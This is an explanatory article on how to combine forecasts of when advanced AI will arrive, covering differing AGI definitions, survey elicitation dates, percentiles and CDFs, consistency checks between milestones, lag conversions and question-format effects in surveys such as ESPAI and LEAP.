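# Combining forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive: differing definitions, survey dates and percentiles

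## What a timeline forecast contains and who makes them

A timeline forecast estimates how likely artificial intelligence is to reach a defined level by given years. AI researchers, trained forecasters, users of prediction websites, small research groups and members of the public all make them. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about human level across most or all intellectual work, though each source sets its own threshold. Readers who want a single answer often average several forecasts or draw them on one chart. The forecasts can rarely be compared directly, because they concern different events, were made in different years and report different points of a probability distribution. The combined date therefore depends a good deal on how the person combining them handles those differences.

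*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (April 2026), a post by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, charts how 13 people, FutureSearch itself and the forecasting website Metaculus have changed their AGI dates since 2023. The 13 include Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. An icon marks the year by which each forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, with a range around it. The post follows named people because a crowd's average can move when its membership changes, even if nobody in it has changed their forecast.

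The author gave three caveats. First, definitions differed between forecasters, and sometimes between one person's earlier and later forecasts; the author kept whatever seemed close enough to "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". Second, the forecast dates are approximate, because the author rounded them to four points (2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026). Third, the forecasters published different kinds of ranges, so the author guessed or extrapolated to convert them all to 80% intervals.

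The author still concluded that most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The caveats probably weaken that conclusion less than one might expect, because it is about direction. Two people who define AGI differently can each still move their forecasts earlier by their own definition. The last move also has direct support from one person forecasting the same event twice. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

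The longer series, shown in a companion chart in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), is less reliable. It starts with April 2025 forecasts of a "superhuman coder" and takes later points from the Q1 update, where the headline milestone is the Automated Coder. Lifland describes the superhuman coder as the somewhat stronger milestone. If FutureSearch used the medians unadjusted, the change of milestone alone would shift the newer forecasts to earlier dates, and the chart would understate how far forecasts moved towards later dates in 2025.

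Neither chart supports conclusions about the levels. Averaging the 15 icons would give a year, but it would be hard to say which event that year was a forecast for.

### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast includes an event, any conditions, a forecaster or group, at least one year paired with a probability, and an elicitation date, which is when the forecaster answered rather than when someone published or cited the answer.

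A question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) illustrates all of these. The Forecasting Research Institute repeats this survey with experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are selected for their accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026. The event was more than half of the panelists agreeing that AGI exists, under a definition the institute supplied. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

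"Experts say 2050" is a fair headline for a forecast that assumes advanced AI will arrive, but it omits that assumption. If someone gives advanced AI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, assuming it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, their overall probability of arrival by 2050 is only 40%.

Forecasts often lack one of these parts. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this leaves nothing to score the prediction against a year later. Even careful forecasters sometimes leave out conditions. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, and that some of its authors had been assuming there would be none. Its forecasts now assume that development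 goes as fast as technically feasible.

The elicitation date is perhaps the easiest part of a forecast to lose. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) credits the forecasting team Samotsvety with a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and 50% by 2041, and dates this to January 2026. The same numbers appear in Samotsvety (2023), from a meeting on 21 January 2023. The wrong date makes a 10% chance over the next few years look like a 10% chance over the next few months.

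### Percentiles, curves and odds

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster says of some milestone that it has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2090. (The numbers are invented.)

| Year | Probability that it has happened by then | Odds | Name for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 1 to 9 | 10th percentile |
| 2040 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50th percentile, or median |
| 2090 | 90% | 9 to 1 | 90th percentile |

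Plotting these points with years on the horizontal axis and joining them produces a cumulative distribution, or CDF, which shows the probability that the event has happened by each year. The curve can be flat but can never fall. With straight lines between the points, the probability for 2035 is 30%. The year in which the curve reaches a given probability is called a percentile. Subtracting the probability for one year from that for a later year gives the chance of arrival between them, which here is 40% for 2030 to 2040.

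The 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. In this example, it begins ten years before the median and ends fifty years after it. Lopsided intervals are normal for AI timelines because the event cannot arrive in the past but can arrive very late. The long tail also makes the average year differ from the median, and in this example it would push the average past 2050.

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. They make differences near certainty easier to see. A nine-point rise from 50% to 59% moves the odds from 1 to about 1.4, while a nine-point rise from 90% to 99% moves them from 9 to 99. Some rules for combining forecasts average odds instead of probabilities, which gives extreme forecasts more weight.

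A CDF also does not have to reach 100%. Two of Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave no year for a 90% chance of AGI, because they put the chance of it ever arriving at between 80% and 90%, with other catastrophes accounting for the rest. The team's published average for the 90% year, 2164, is the mean of the other six answers, which makes the group look more confident of eventual AGI than it was.

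### The main kinds of source

The best-known survey of researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the Berkeley group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ*, the group writes to every author it can reach who has published in a set of leading venues, pays respondents, and keeps the invitation vague so that people worried about AI are not much more likely to take part. In October 2023, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those contacted. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability for a milestone. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

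AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis included 1,580 respondents and gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. HLMI is the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2098.

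ESPAI invites people who have published recently, while LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first round, in summer 2025, and the eighth. The experts in that group raised their rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, and because the same people answered both times, the rise wasn't caused by a change in who responded.

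Any Metaculus user can enter a forecast and revise it later, and the site publishes the community's combined curve. A 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), with 1,741 forecasters, gives a 25% chance by November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041, and a 1.4% chance of a date after 2199. A copy that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March 2026 has the central estimate at September 2032.

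Samotsvety is a much smaller team with a strong forecasting record. Its members discuss a question before answering separately. The team says this record comes mostly from geopolitical and technological questions that resolve within a year. Its eight medians for AGI ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a mean of 2041, which is the figure people quote, and a median of 2038.

Individuals publish forecasts too. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Alexander reports mostly deferring to the AI Futures Project, and to Lifland's later dates in particular, so counting Alexander's and Lifland's forecasts as two opinions partly counts Lifland's twice. Samotsvety also thanked Lifland, among others, for contributing to its 2023 discussion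 or forecasts.

The AI Futures Project combines personal judgment with an explicit model that calculates a date from stated inputs. The model's simplest version extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median guesses in summer 2026 were that uplift stood at 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, reaching spring 2028. Because all three inputs are one person's guesses, a model of this kind is less independent of expert opinion than it looks.

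Public polls measure the expectations of people with no special knowledge of AI. LEAP's public sample answers the same questions as the specialists, so their forecasts can be compared. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median member of the public said 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028.

AI systems may soon join these forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. They did markedly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and many AGI questions are conditional.

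### Why people combine them

People usually combine forecasts because no group is good enough to rely on alone. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review from a careers-advice organisation, finds a serious weakness in each of five groups. Company leaders see the next models first but have a financial stake in the answer, published researchers are not trained forecasters, and superforecasters earned their records on near-term events. The review ends up putting "some weight on all the groups". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, likewise favour comparing several imperfect signals over trusting any single one. They add that differing definitions account for only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions.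 Forecasters answering the same question would therefore still disagree, and their answers would still need to be combined.

Combining forecasts helps most when their errors point in different directions. Averaging forecasts that share an error gives a more stable number but doesn't remove the error, and recent errors have mostly pointed the same way. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders predicted slightly faster progress. In the December 2024 ESPAI round, the researchers' median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

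A careless average of the forecasts in the April 2026 charts may also not describe any event. These are some of the medians from the sources above.

| Forecast | Reported by | Asked | Event, in brief | Year at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers | Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists, assuming they do before 2100 | 2050 |
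| Metaculus users | Longterm Wiki | March 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Samotsvety team | Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes a demanding Turing test | 2041 |
| Scott Alexander | Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge work jobs | 2034 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI replaces a company's software engineers | 2028 |

The plain average is 2038. Replacing ESPAI's year for every task with its year for every occupation, 2098, raises the average to 2047, even though both figures come from the same survey and nobody's opinion has changed.

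Someone who wants a combined forecast that means something has to work through these steps, roughly in this order:

1. Check whether the forecasts are about the same event.
2. Allow for how the question was put, since asking for a year and asking for a probability can draw different answers from similar people.
3. Work out what each reported year or range stands for, including any condition behind it.
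4. Build a full curve from the two or three percentiles that most sources publish.
5. Bring forecasts from different years up to a common date.
6. Decide whose forecasts to include and how much weight each gets.
7. Pool the curves into one.
8. Vary the earlier choices, see how far the result moves, and report that along with the result.

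## Checking whether forecasts predict the same event

People use the word "timelines" for predictions of different events. TheZvi's November 2026 blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several: the first system with some particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death. Two forecasters could give the same year for different events on this list and still disagree about almost everything else.

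The forecasts that people usually combine are mostly about what AI systems can do, but their definitions still differ. Some require robots, for example, and some allow the AI to cost more than the people it replaces. The definitions below include full automation of labor (FAOL), which is the ESPAI question about every occupation, and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), the AI Futures Project's name for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also include two versions of transformative AI, which people define by the size of its effect on the economy or society.

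| Event | Physical work? | Human standard to beat | Cost limit | Feasible or in use? | Who judges arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (ESPAI) | Yes, every task | Human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Feasible | Nobody named |
| FAOL (ESPAI) | Yes, every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Feasible | Nobody named |
| AGI (LEAP, main wording) | No | 90th-percentile professional in each occupation | Five times the cost of human labour | On sale, not necessarily in wide use | A majority of LEAP panelists |
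| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No | Pass marks on a list of tests | None | Demonstrated | Metaculus, from the listed tests |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Yes, a robotics test | Pass marks on a harder list | None | Demonstrated | Metaculus, from the listed tests |
| AGI (Samotsvety) | No | A top-5% person who can consult experts | None | Feasible | Judges in a Turing test |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | No | All of an AI company's software engineers | None stated, but the company must prefer the AI | Good enough that the company would choose it | Nobody named |
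| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | No | Top human experts | None | Feasible | Nobody named |
| Transformative AI, by growth | Not specified | None | None | In use on a huge scale | GDP statistics |
| Transformative AI, by historical impact | Not specified | None | None | In use on a huge scale | Nobody named |

Two forecasts can predict different events even if their definitions differ in only one column. For example, a system that outperformed every expert but cost a thousand times an expert's salary would count as TED-AI, but not as HLMI or LEAP's AGI.

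### Wordings that need a closer look

LEAP's row depends on which of two definitions is used, because the Forecasting Research Institute gives both in the same post. The main text describes a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, for at most five times the cost of human labour. A footnote describes a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote sets a higher standard of performance, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require the system to outperform people in every occupation, so neither definition is harder to meet in every respect.

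Panelists probably saw the longer wording, because the main text presents it as part of the question and reports the 80% probability as a forecast "according to this definition", while the footnote is attached to a passing mention of AGI timelines in the introduction. This is an inference from the post's layout, and LEAP's own question text would show which wording panelists saw.

LEAP's panelists are also predicting a vote by the panel itself, so the question can be scored. But the panel could agree years after the system appears, or too early if its members are easily impressed. This approach caused a more serious problem in an earlier LEAP question. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that LEAP asked what percentage of its 2030 panelists would choose "rapid" as the description of AI progress, then treated the answers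 as probabilities of rapid progress. The two can differ. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate, and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid anyway, should answer 30% to LEAP's question but put the probability of rapid progress at about 0%. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings stood. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of a definite result.

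The two Metaculus questions rely on lists of tests. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the list for a similar question from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. For that question, a single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, do well on interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Hadshar ranks the XPT question as harder than Metaculus's weaker question and easier than its stronger one.

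Tests like these make arrival fairly easy to judge, but they can miss what most readers care about. A model could do most office work before anyone tested how quickly it learns an old video game. Both Metaculus questions were apparently still open in February 2026, when *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gave medians of February 2028 for the weaker and July 2033 for the stronger. Anyone using them later would need to check whether they are still open, particularly the weaker one, because a resolved question no longer provides a forecast.

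Samotsvety also used an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI and the human participants try to prove they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of those participants. The team acknowledged that judges might be able to unmask an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable, so it told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit". That was probably sensible, but it means we can't know from the written rule exactly what the eight forecasters had in mind.

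Forecasters sometimes forecast a different event from the one a question defines, even without instructions to do so. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) includes Daniel Kokotajlo's 2018 Metaculus forecast of a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Kokotajlo took the question to mean something like TED-AI, although under its terms it might resolve earlier.

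A group's wording can also change over time. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project described TED-AI as at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was describing it both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI better than top experts at "virtually all tasks". These descriptions almost certainly refer to the same milestone, but copying only the last phrase into a table would make the forecast appear to include physical tasks such as surgery and plumbing.

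Definitions of "transformative AI" vary the most. One that Hadshar quotes is software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra, who built a well-known forecasting model around transformative AI, considers it an easier milestone than HLMI, because machines could transform the economy by complementing human workers without replacing them at every task. Another definition requires a year in which world GDP is more than 15% above its previous annual peak. Forecasters seem to consider that milestone much harder to reach. In a survey after the XPT, the superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance of happening by 2070, compared with 13% for AGI, which the survey defined as either cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or an equally profound transformation. A chart with a single "transformative AI" category could therefore group the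 easiest and hardest events it covers under one label.

### The ordering rule

Some definitions have a logical order, which provides a check on the numbers. If event A cannot happen without event B, then every possible future in which A has happened by some year is also a future in which B has happened by then. Therefore:

P(A by *t*) ≤ P(B by *t*), for every year *t*.

A's cumulative curve can touch B's but never rise above it, so each percentile of A must come in the same year as the same percentile of B, or later.

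The rule also applies to two dates for the same event, since something that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. But the superforecasters in Hadshar's data gave the growth version of transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070 and a 3% chance by 2100. The AI specialists' forecasts were more inconsistent, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. One question called the event transformative AI and the other asked only about economic growth, so respondents may not have noticed that they were forecasting the same thing twice. At least one forecast in each pair must differ from what the group would say on reflection.

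That conclusion requires the forecasts to come from the same people. A violation between different groups indicates that they disagree, and can show by how much. At the end of October 2022, Metaculus users had a median of 2028 for their weaker AGI question and 2040 for the stronger one. They weren't asked the XPT question, but if Hadshar's ranking is right, their median for it would have been between those years, at least 20 years earlier than the XPT superforecasters' forecast of 2060.

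The forecasts also need to have been made at the same time. In August 2026, Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AIs. Linear interpolation puts his chance at about 19% by the start of 2028. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November, gives each author's chance that TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028, and all of these fall between 35% and 65%. Such an AI could presumably replace software engineers, so if the two sets of forecasts were treated as simultaneous, Lifland's chance for the easier milestone would look far too low. But he had changed his mind in between,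 mainly because of a report in which the AI evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

The forecasts also have to assume the same conditions. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone could give TED-AI a higher chance under that assumption than they give the Automated Coder without it, and still be consistent.

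### Why HLMI and FAOL have such different dates

Answers to the two main questions in ESPAI appear to break the ordering rule by decades. HLMI requires machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL sets the same standard for every occupation, and arrives when it would be possible to build such machines. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Since an occupation is either a collection of tasks or one complicated task, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

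It has been much later in every round. The table shows the years at which the combined forecasts reached 50%. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from Portfolio's article on the 2024 round.

| Survey round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

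The 2023 curves conflict more than their medians suggest. The FAOL curve reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so a straight line between those points gives about 15% for 2047. The HLMI curve was at 50% that year, and under the rule FAOL should have been at least as high.

Averaging can't have caused the violation, because if every respondent's curve satisfied the rule, the average of those curves would too. The two questions probably didn't reach different kinds of people, either. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question, but the survey assigns many of its question variants at random.

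Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. They suggest that if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording or presentation of a question changed the answer. It is also possible that respondents see the two as less closely connected than the definitions imply. The context of the questions also differed in two ways that might matter.

First, only respondents answering the HLMI questions were told to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or some other disaster to hold up research would therefore give HLMI an earlier date. This could explain part of the gap but hardly all of it. Suppose that by 2047 HLMI has a 50% chance if science continues undisrupted, and FAOL has a 15% chance overall. For the assumption alone to explain the difference, respondents would have to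 believe there is at most a 30% chance that science continues undisrupted until 2047, since 30% of 50% is 15%. Nothing else in the survey suggests that AI researchers are that pessimistic about the next two decades of science.

The other difference seems more promising. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents predicted when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and gave a date for that too. Someone who has just considered a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. It's unclear which answer is better. Thinking about hard cases might correct an oversight, since the last task to be automated determines the date for all of them, but one vivid example might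 also have too much influence.

The survey also provides a third estimate, based on how much of the way to human-level performance respondents said their own research area had come while they worked in it. Extrapolating those rates gave a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. I would be wary of giving this estimate much weight, because each respondent described a single area, and machines could not do everything until the slowest area reached human level.

 

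Whatever the explanation, the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is too unstable to be a real delay between two events. It has ranged from 56 to 104 years, and between 2016 and 2022 the FAOL date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. Someone who believes the questions describe one event can merge the answers, as Adamczewski did in a reanalysis of the survey. Other options are to choose one question and say so, or to use both in every later step and report two results. Forecasts are commonly combined using HLMI alone, without mentioning FAOL. This is the hardest choice to justify because it hides the survey's largest source of uncertainty.

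Careful readers also get FAOL wrong. The summary of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues says that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but AI Impacts told respondents to disregard deployment. The name makes this an easy mistake. Because the survey didn't ask about adoption, the 69 years between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts contain no information about how long it would take. The mistake makes the gap look reasonable because the 69 years seem to be the time businesses would take to adopt machines that can already do everything. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and the human researchers who checked the facts also missed the error.

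The report is more careful about definitions elsewhere. It separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society into three stages. It defines AGI by capability, as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, and describes this as related but not identical to HLMI. "Most" work is a lower bar than "every task", so forecasts of RAND's AGI should be earlier than forecasts of HLMI by the same people. Sarma and colleagues also note that between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. They trust the shared direction more than either date, which seems right.

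### Converting one event into another with a lag

If B normally comes after A, a forecast of A can become a forecast of B by adding the time between them:

T_B = T_A + L

Here T_A and T_B are the arrival dates and L is the lag. All three are uncertain, so each has a distribution. Adding the median lag to the median date for A does not necessarily give the median date for B.

Adding the median lag between A and B to A's median date can give a date far from B's median. Suppose A has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2050, while the lag has a 60% chance of being 1 year and a 40% chance of being 20 years. The medians are 2030 and 1 year, which add up to 2031. If the lag doesn't depend on when A arrives, B has only a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of arriving in 2031, because that requires both an early A and a short lag. B has another 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) of arriving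 in 2050, after an early A and a long lag. That brings the cumulative probability to 60%, so B's median is 2050, 19 years later than the sum of the medians.

Differences are less extreme in real forecasts. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, in Astral Codex Ten, gives separate estimates for AGI and for a "superhuman gap", the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The gap has a 25% chance of being under 1 year, 50% of being under 4 and 75% of being under 10. Adding its median to Alexander's 2034 median for AGI gives 2038. Combining the two distributions as if they were independent gives a median of about 2043. This calculation joins the published points with straight lines, starts in 2026 and caps the gap at 40 years.

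The AGI date and the lag that follows probably aren't independent, though. Alexander expects AI that speeds up AI research to bring AGI sooner and shorten the lag, while a shortage of computing power could delay AGI and lengthen the lag. Medians do add if earlier arrivals always come with shorter lags, or if the lag is fixed. So the answer implied by Alexander's figures is probably between 2038 and 2043, and the published percentiles can't narrow that range.

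The best way to avoid the problem is to forecast both dates together. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), each simulated run has its own dates for milestones from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, so the lag between milestones can differ depending on whether coding automation comes early or late.

In Brendan Halstead's forecast in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the lag between the Automated Coder and TED-AI still depends heavily on judgment. Halstead limited the lag because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, which could speed up the later stages. Each run was equally likely to have a maximum lag of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum. A run with an eight-year lag would therefore keep it half the time, and otherwise drop to five years or two. Halstead also worried about bottlenecks that the model doesn't include, and gave each run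 a 25% chance of a six-month minimum lag. Finally, the runs were reweighted to match Halstead's own forecast for the Automated Coder.

The same group's other estimates of the time between automated coding and more general AI range from about one to six years. In April 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland simply added a year to a 2030 median for the superhuman coder to get 2031 for AGI. By January 2026, Lifland's medians were early 2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI, about three years apart. Kokotajlo's medians that month were late 2029 and December 2030, about one year apart. Lifland had also adjusted the model's output by moving the Automated Coder a year and a half later and TED-AI a year and a half earlier, so the model's own dates must have been about six years apart.

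Metaculus provides a comparison from outside the group. In October 2022, its medians for the weaker and stronger AGI questions were 12 years apart. By February 2026 the gap was between five and six years, because the stronger question's median had moved about seven years earlier while the weaker one's had stayed in 2028. A standard conversion of 12 years, adopted in 2022, would therefore have been about double the actual gap by February 2026.

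Each of these lags is either a difference between forecasts or the output of a model whose inputs are partly guesses. Nobody can measure the real lag until both milestones have happened.

### When to convert and when to keep forecasts apart

Conversion is most defensible when the two events are similar in kind, their order is clear, and the lag between them is short compared with the uncertainty in the original forecast. Converting from the Automated Coder to TED-AI roughly meets these conditions. The lag might be one year or six, which is short compared with the 80% interval in Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder, June 2027 to October 2070. The lag should preferably come from the same forecaster as the original date, since adding Lifland's lag to Kokotajlo's dates would produce a forecast that neither of them made. The conversion should also include uncertainty in the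 lag, and the result should be labelled as a conversion.

Converting a forecast of feasibility into one of widespread use is much harder to defend. Alexander also estimates a "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, with a 25% chance that it is under 3 years and a 50% chance that it is under 10. Alexander gives no 75% figure, arguing that by then other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete. Without the upper part of this distribution, the later part of the converted forecast can't be calculated. The median is also a compromise between very different possibilities, since AI might organise its own adoption or regulators might delay it for years.

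Forecasts should be kept separate when neither event requires the other. Metaculus' stronger question includes a robotics test that TED-AI could fail, and TED-AI has to match top experts in fields that Metaculus' tests don't cover. Either could come first, so adding a lag can't convert a forecast of one into a forecast of the other. Forecasts of transformative AI defined by economic growth should also be kept separate, because its timing depends on investment, regulation and the rest of the economy, and forecasters in the XPT survey gave answers about it that contradicted their own.

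A forecast of one event can limit the probability of another even when it is hard to convert into a forecast of that event. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was November 2027. If TED-AI requires that milestone, Kokotajlo's probability for TED-AI by then could be at most 50%, however long the lag between the two.

The six medians at the start had a plain average of 2038. Removing HLMI and Metaculus' general AI question, which both include physical work, leaves four forecasts about mostly cognitive work: LEAP's 2050, Samotsvety's 2041, Alexander's 2034 and Kokotajlo's 2028 for the Automated Coder, given in April 2026. Adding one year to Kokotajlo's date to approximate TED-AI gives an average between 2038 and 2039, adding six years gives one just before 2040, and leaving Kokotajlo out gives 2042. The first of these averages is close to the original 2038, but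 it comes from forecasts of roughly similar events. Those forecasts still have different elicitation dates, and LEAP's still assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

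## Allowing for how the question was asked

Similar people forecasting the same event can give dates decades apart if some are asked for years and others for probabilities. AI Impacts tested this in ESPAI by randomly assigning each respondent to one of two question formats for the whole survey. Half used the fixed-probabilities format, giving the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half used the fixed-years format, giving the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and usually 50 years.

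Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the fixed-years group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years, and the fixed-probabilities group's after 17. The groups had 837 and 875 people, so chance differences from random assignment are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups' curves. The fixed-probabilities group alone would have given 2040, and the fixed-years group alone 2057.

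### Two curves from one pool of respondents

The same gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answer to each question in the 2023 survey.

| Event | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance within each period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
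| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

(The HLMI question stops at 40 years because of a typo in 2016, which AI Impacts kept so that later rounds would match.)

Medians allow a direct comparison of the two groups. If half of one group gives HLMI at least a 50% chance within 40 years, then half of a similar group should put the 50% point at 40 years or sooner. The fixed-probabilities group's median for that point was 20 years. Drawing straight lines between that group's medians converts the gap in years into a difference in probability.

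| Years after 2023 | Chance of HLMI, fixed probabilities | Chance of HLMI, fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 77% | 50% |

The most sceptical respondents in the two groups differed by a similar factor. About 15% of the fixed-years group gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less within 40 years. If the groups had agreed, about 15% of the other group would have put the 10% point at least 40 years away, but the latest 15% of its answers started at only 20 years.

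For FAOL, the 10% points are fairly close, at 40 and 50 years. The 50% points are harder to compare, because the median fixed-years respondent gave only a 10% chance by the last date offered. Any 50% date for that group depends on extrapolating well beyond most of its members' answers.

The format effect had already appeared in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The median fixed-probabilities respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the median fixed-years respondent gave it a 30% chance. The researchers had seen the same pattern in earlier tests on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and concluded that people consistently give later forecasts in the fixed-years format.

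For the 32 narrower tasks in the same survey, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the question format mainly changes how long the late tail is, while for HLMI it moves the whole curve. For 15 of these tasks, the fixed-probabilities group's median for a 50% chance was exactly ten years. The fixed-years group's median chance within ten years was below 50% for seven of those 15, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. The formats differ much more at the top of the curve. For 16 tasks, the fixed-probabilities group's 90% point fell on one of the years used in the other format, and the fixed-years group gave less than a 90% chance by that year for 14 of them.

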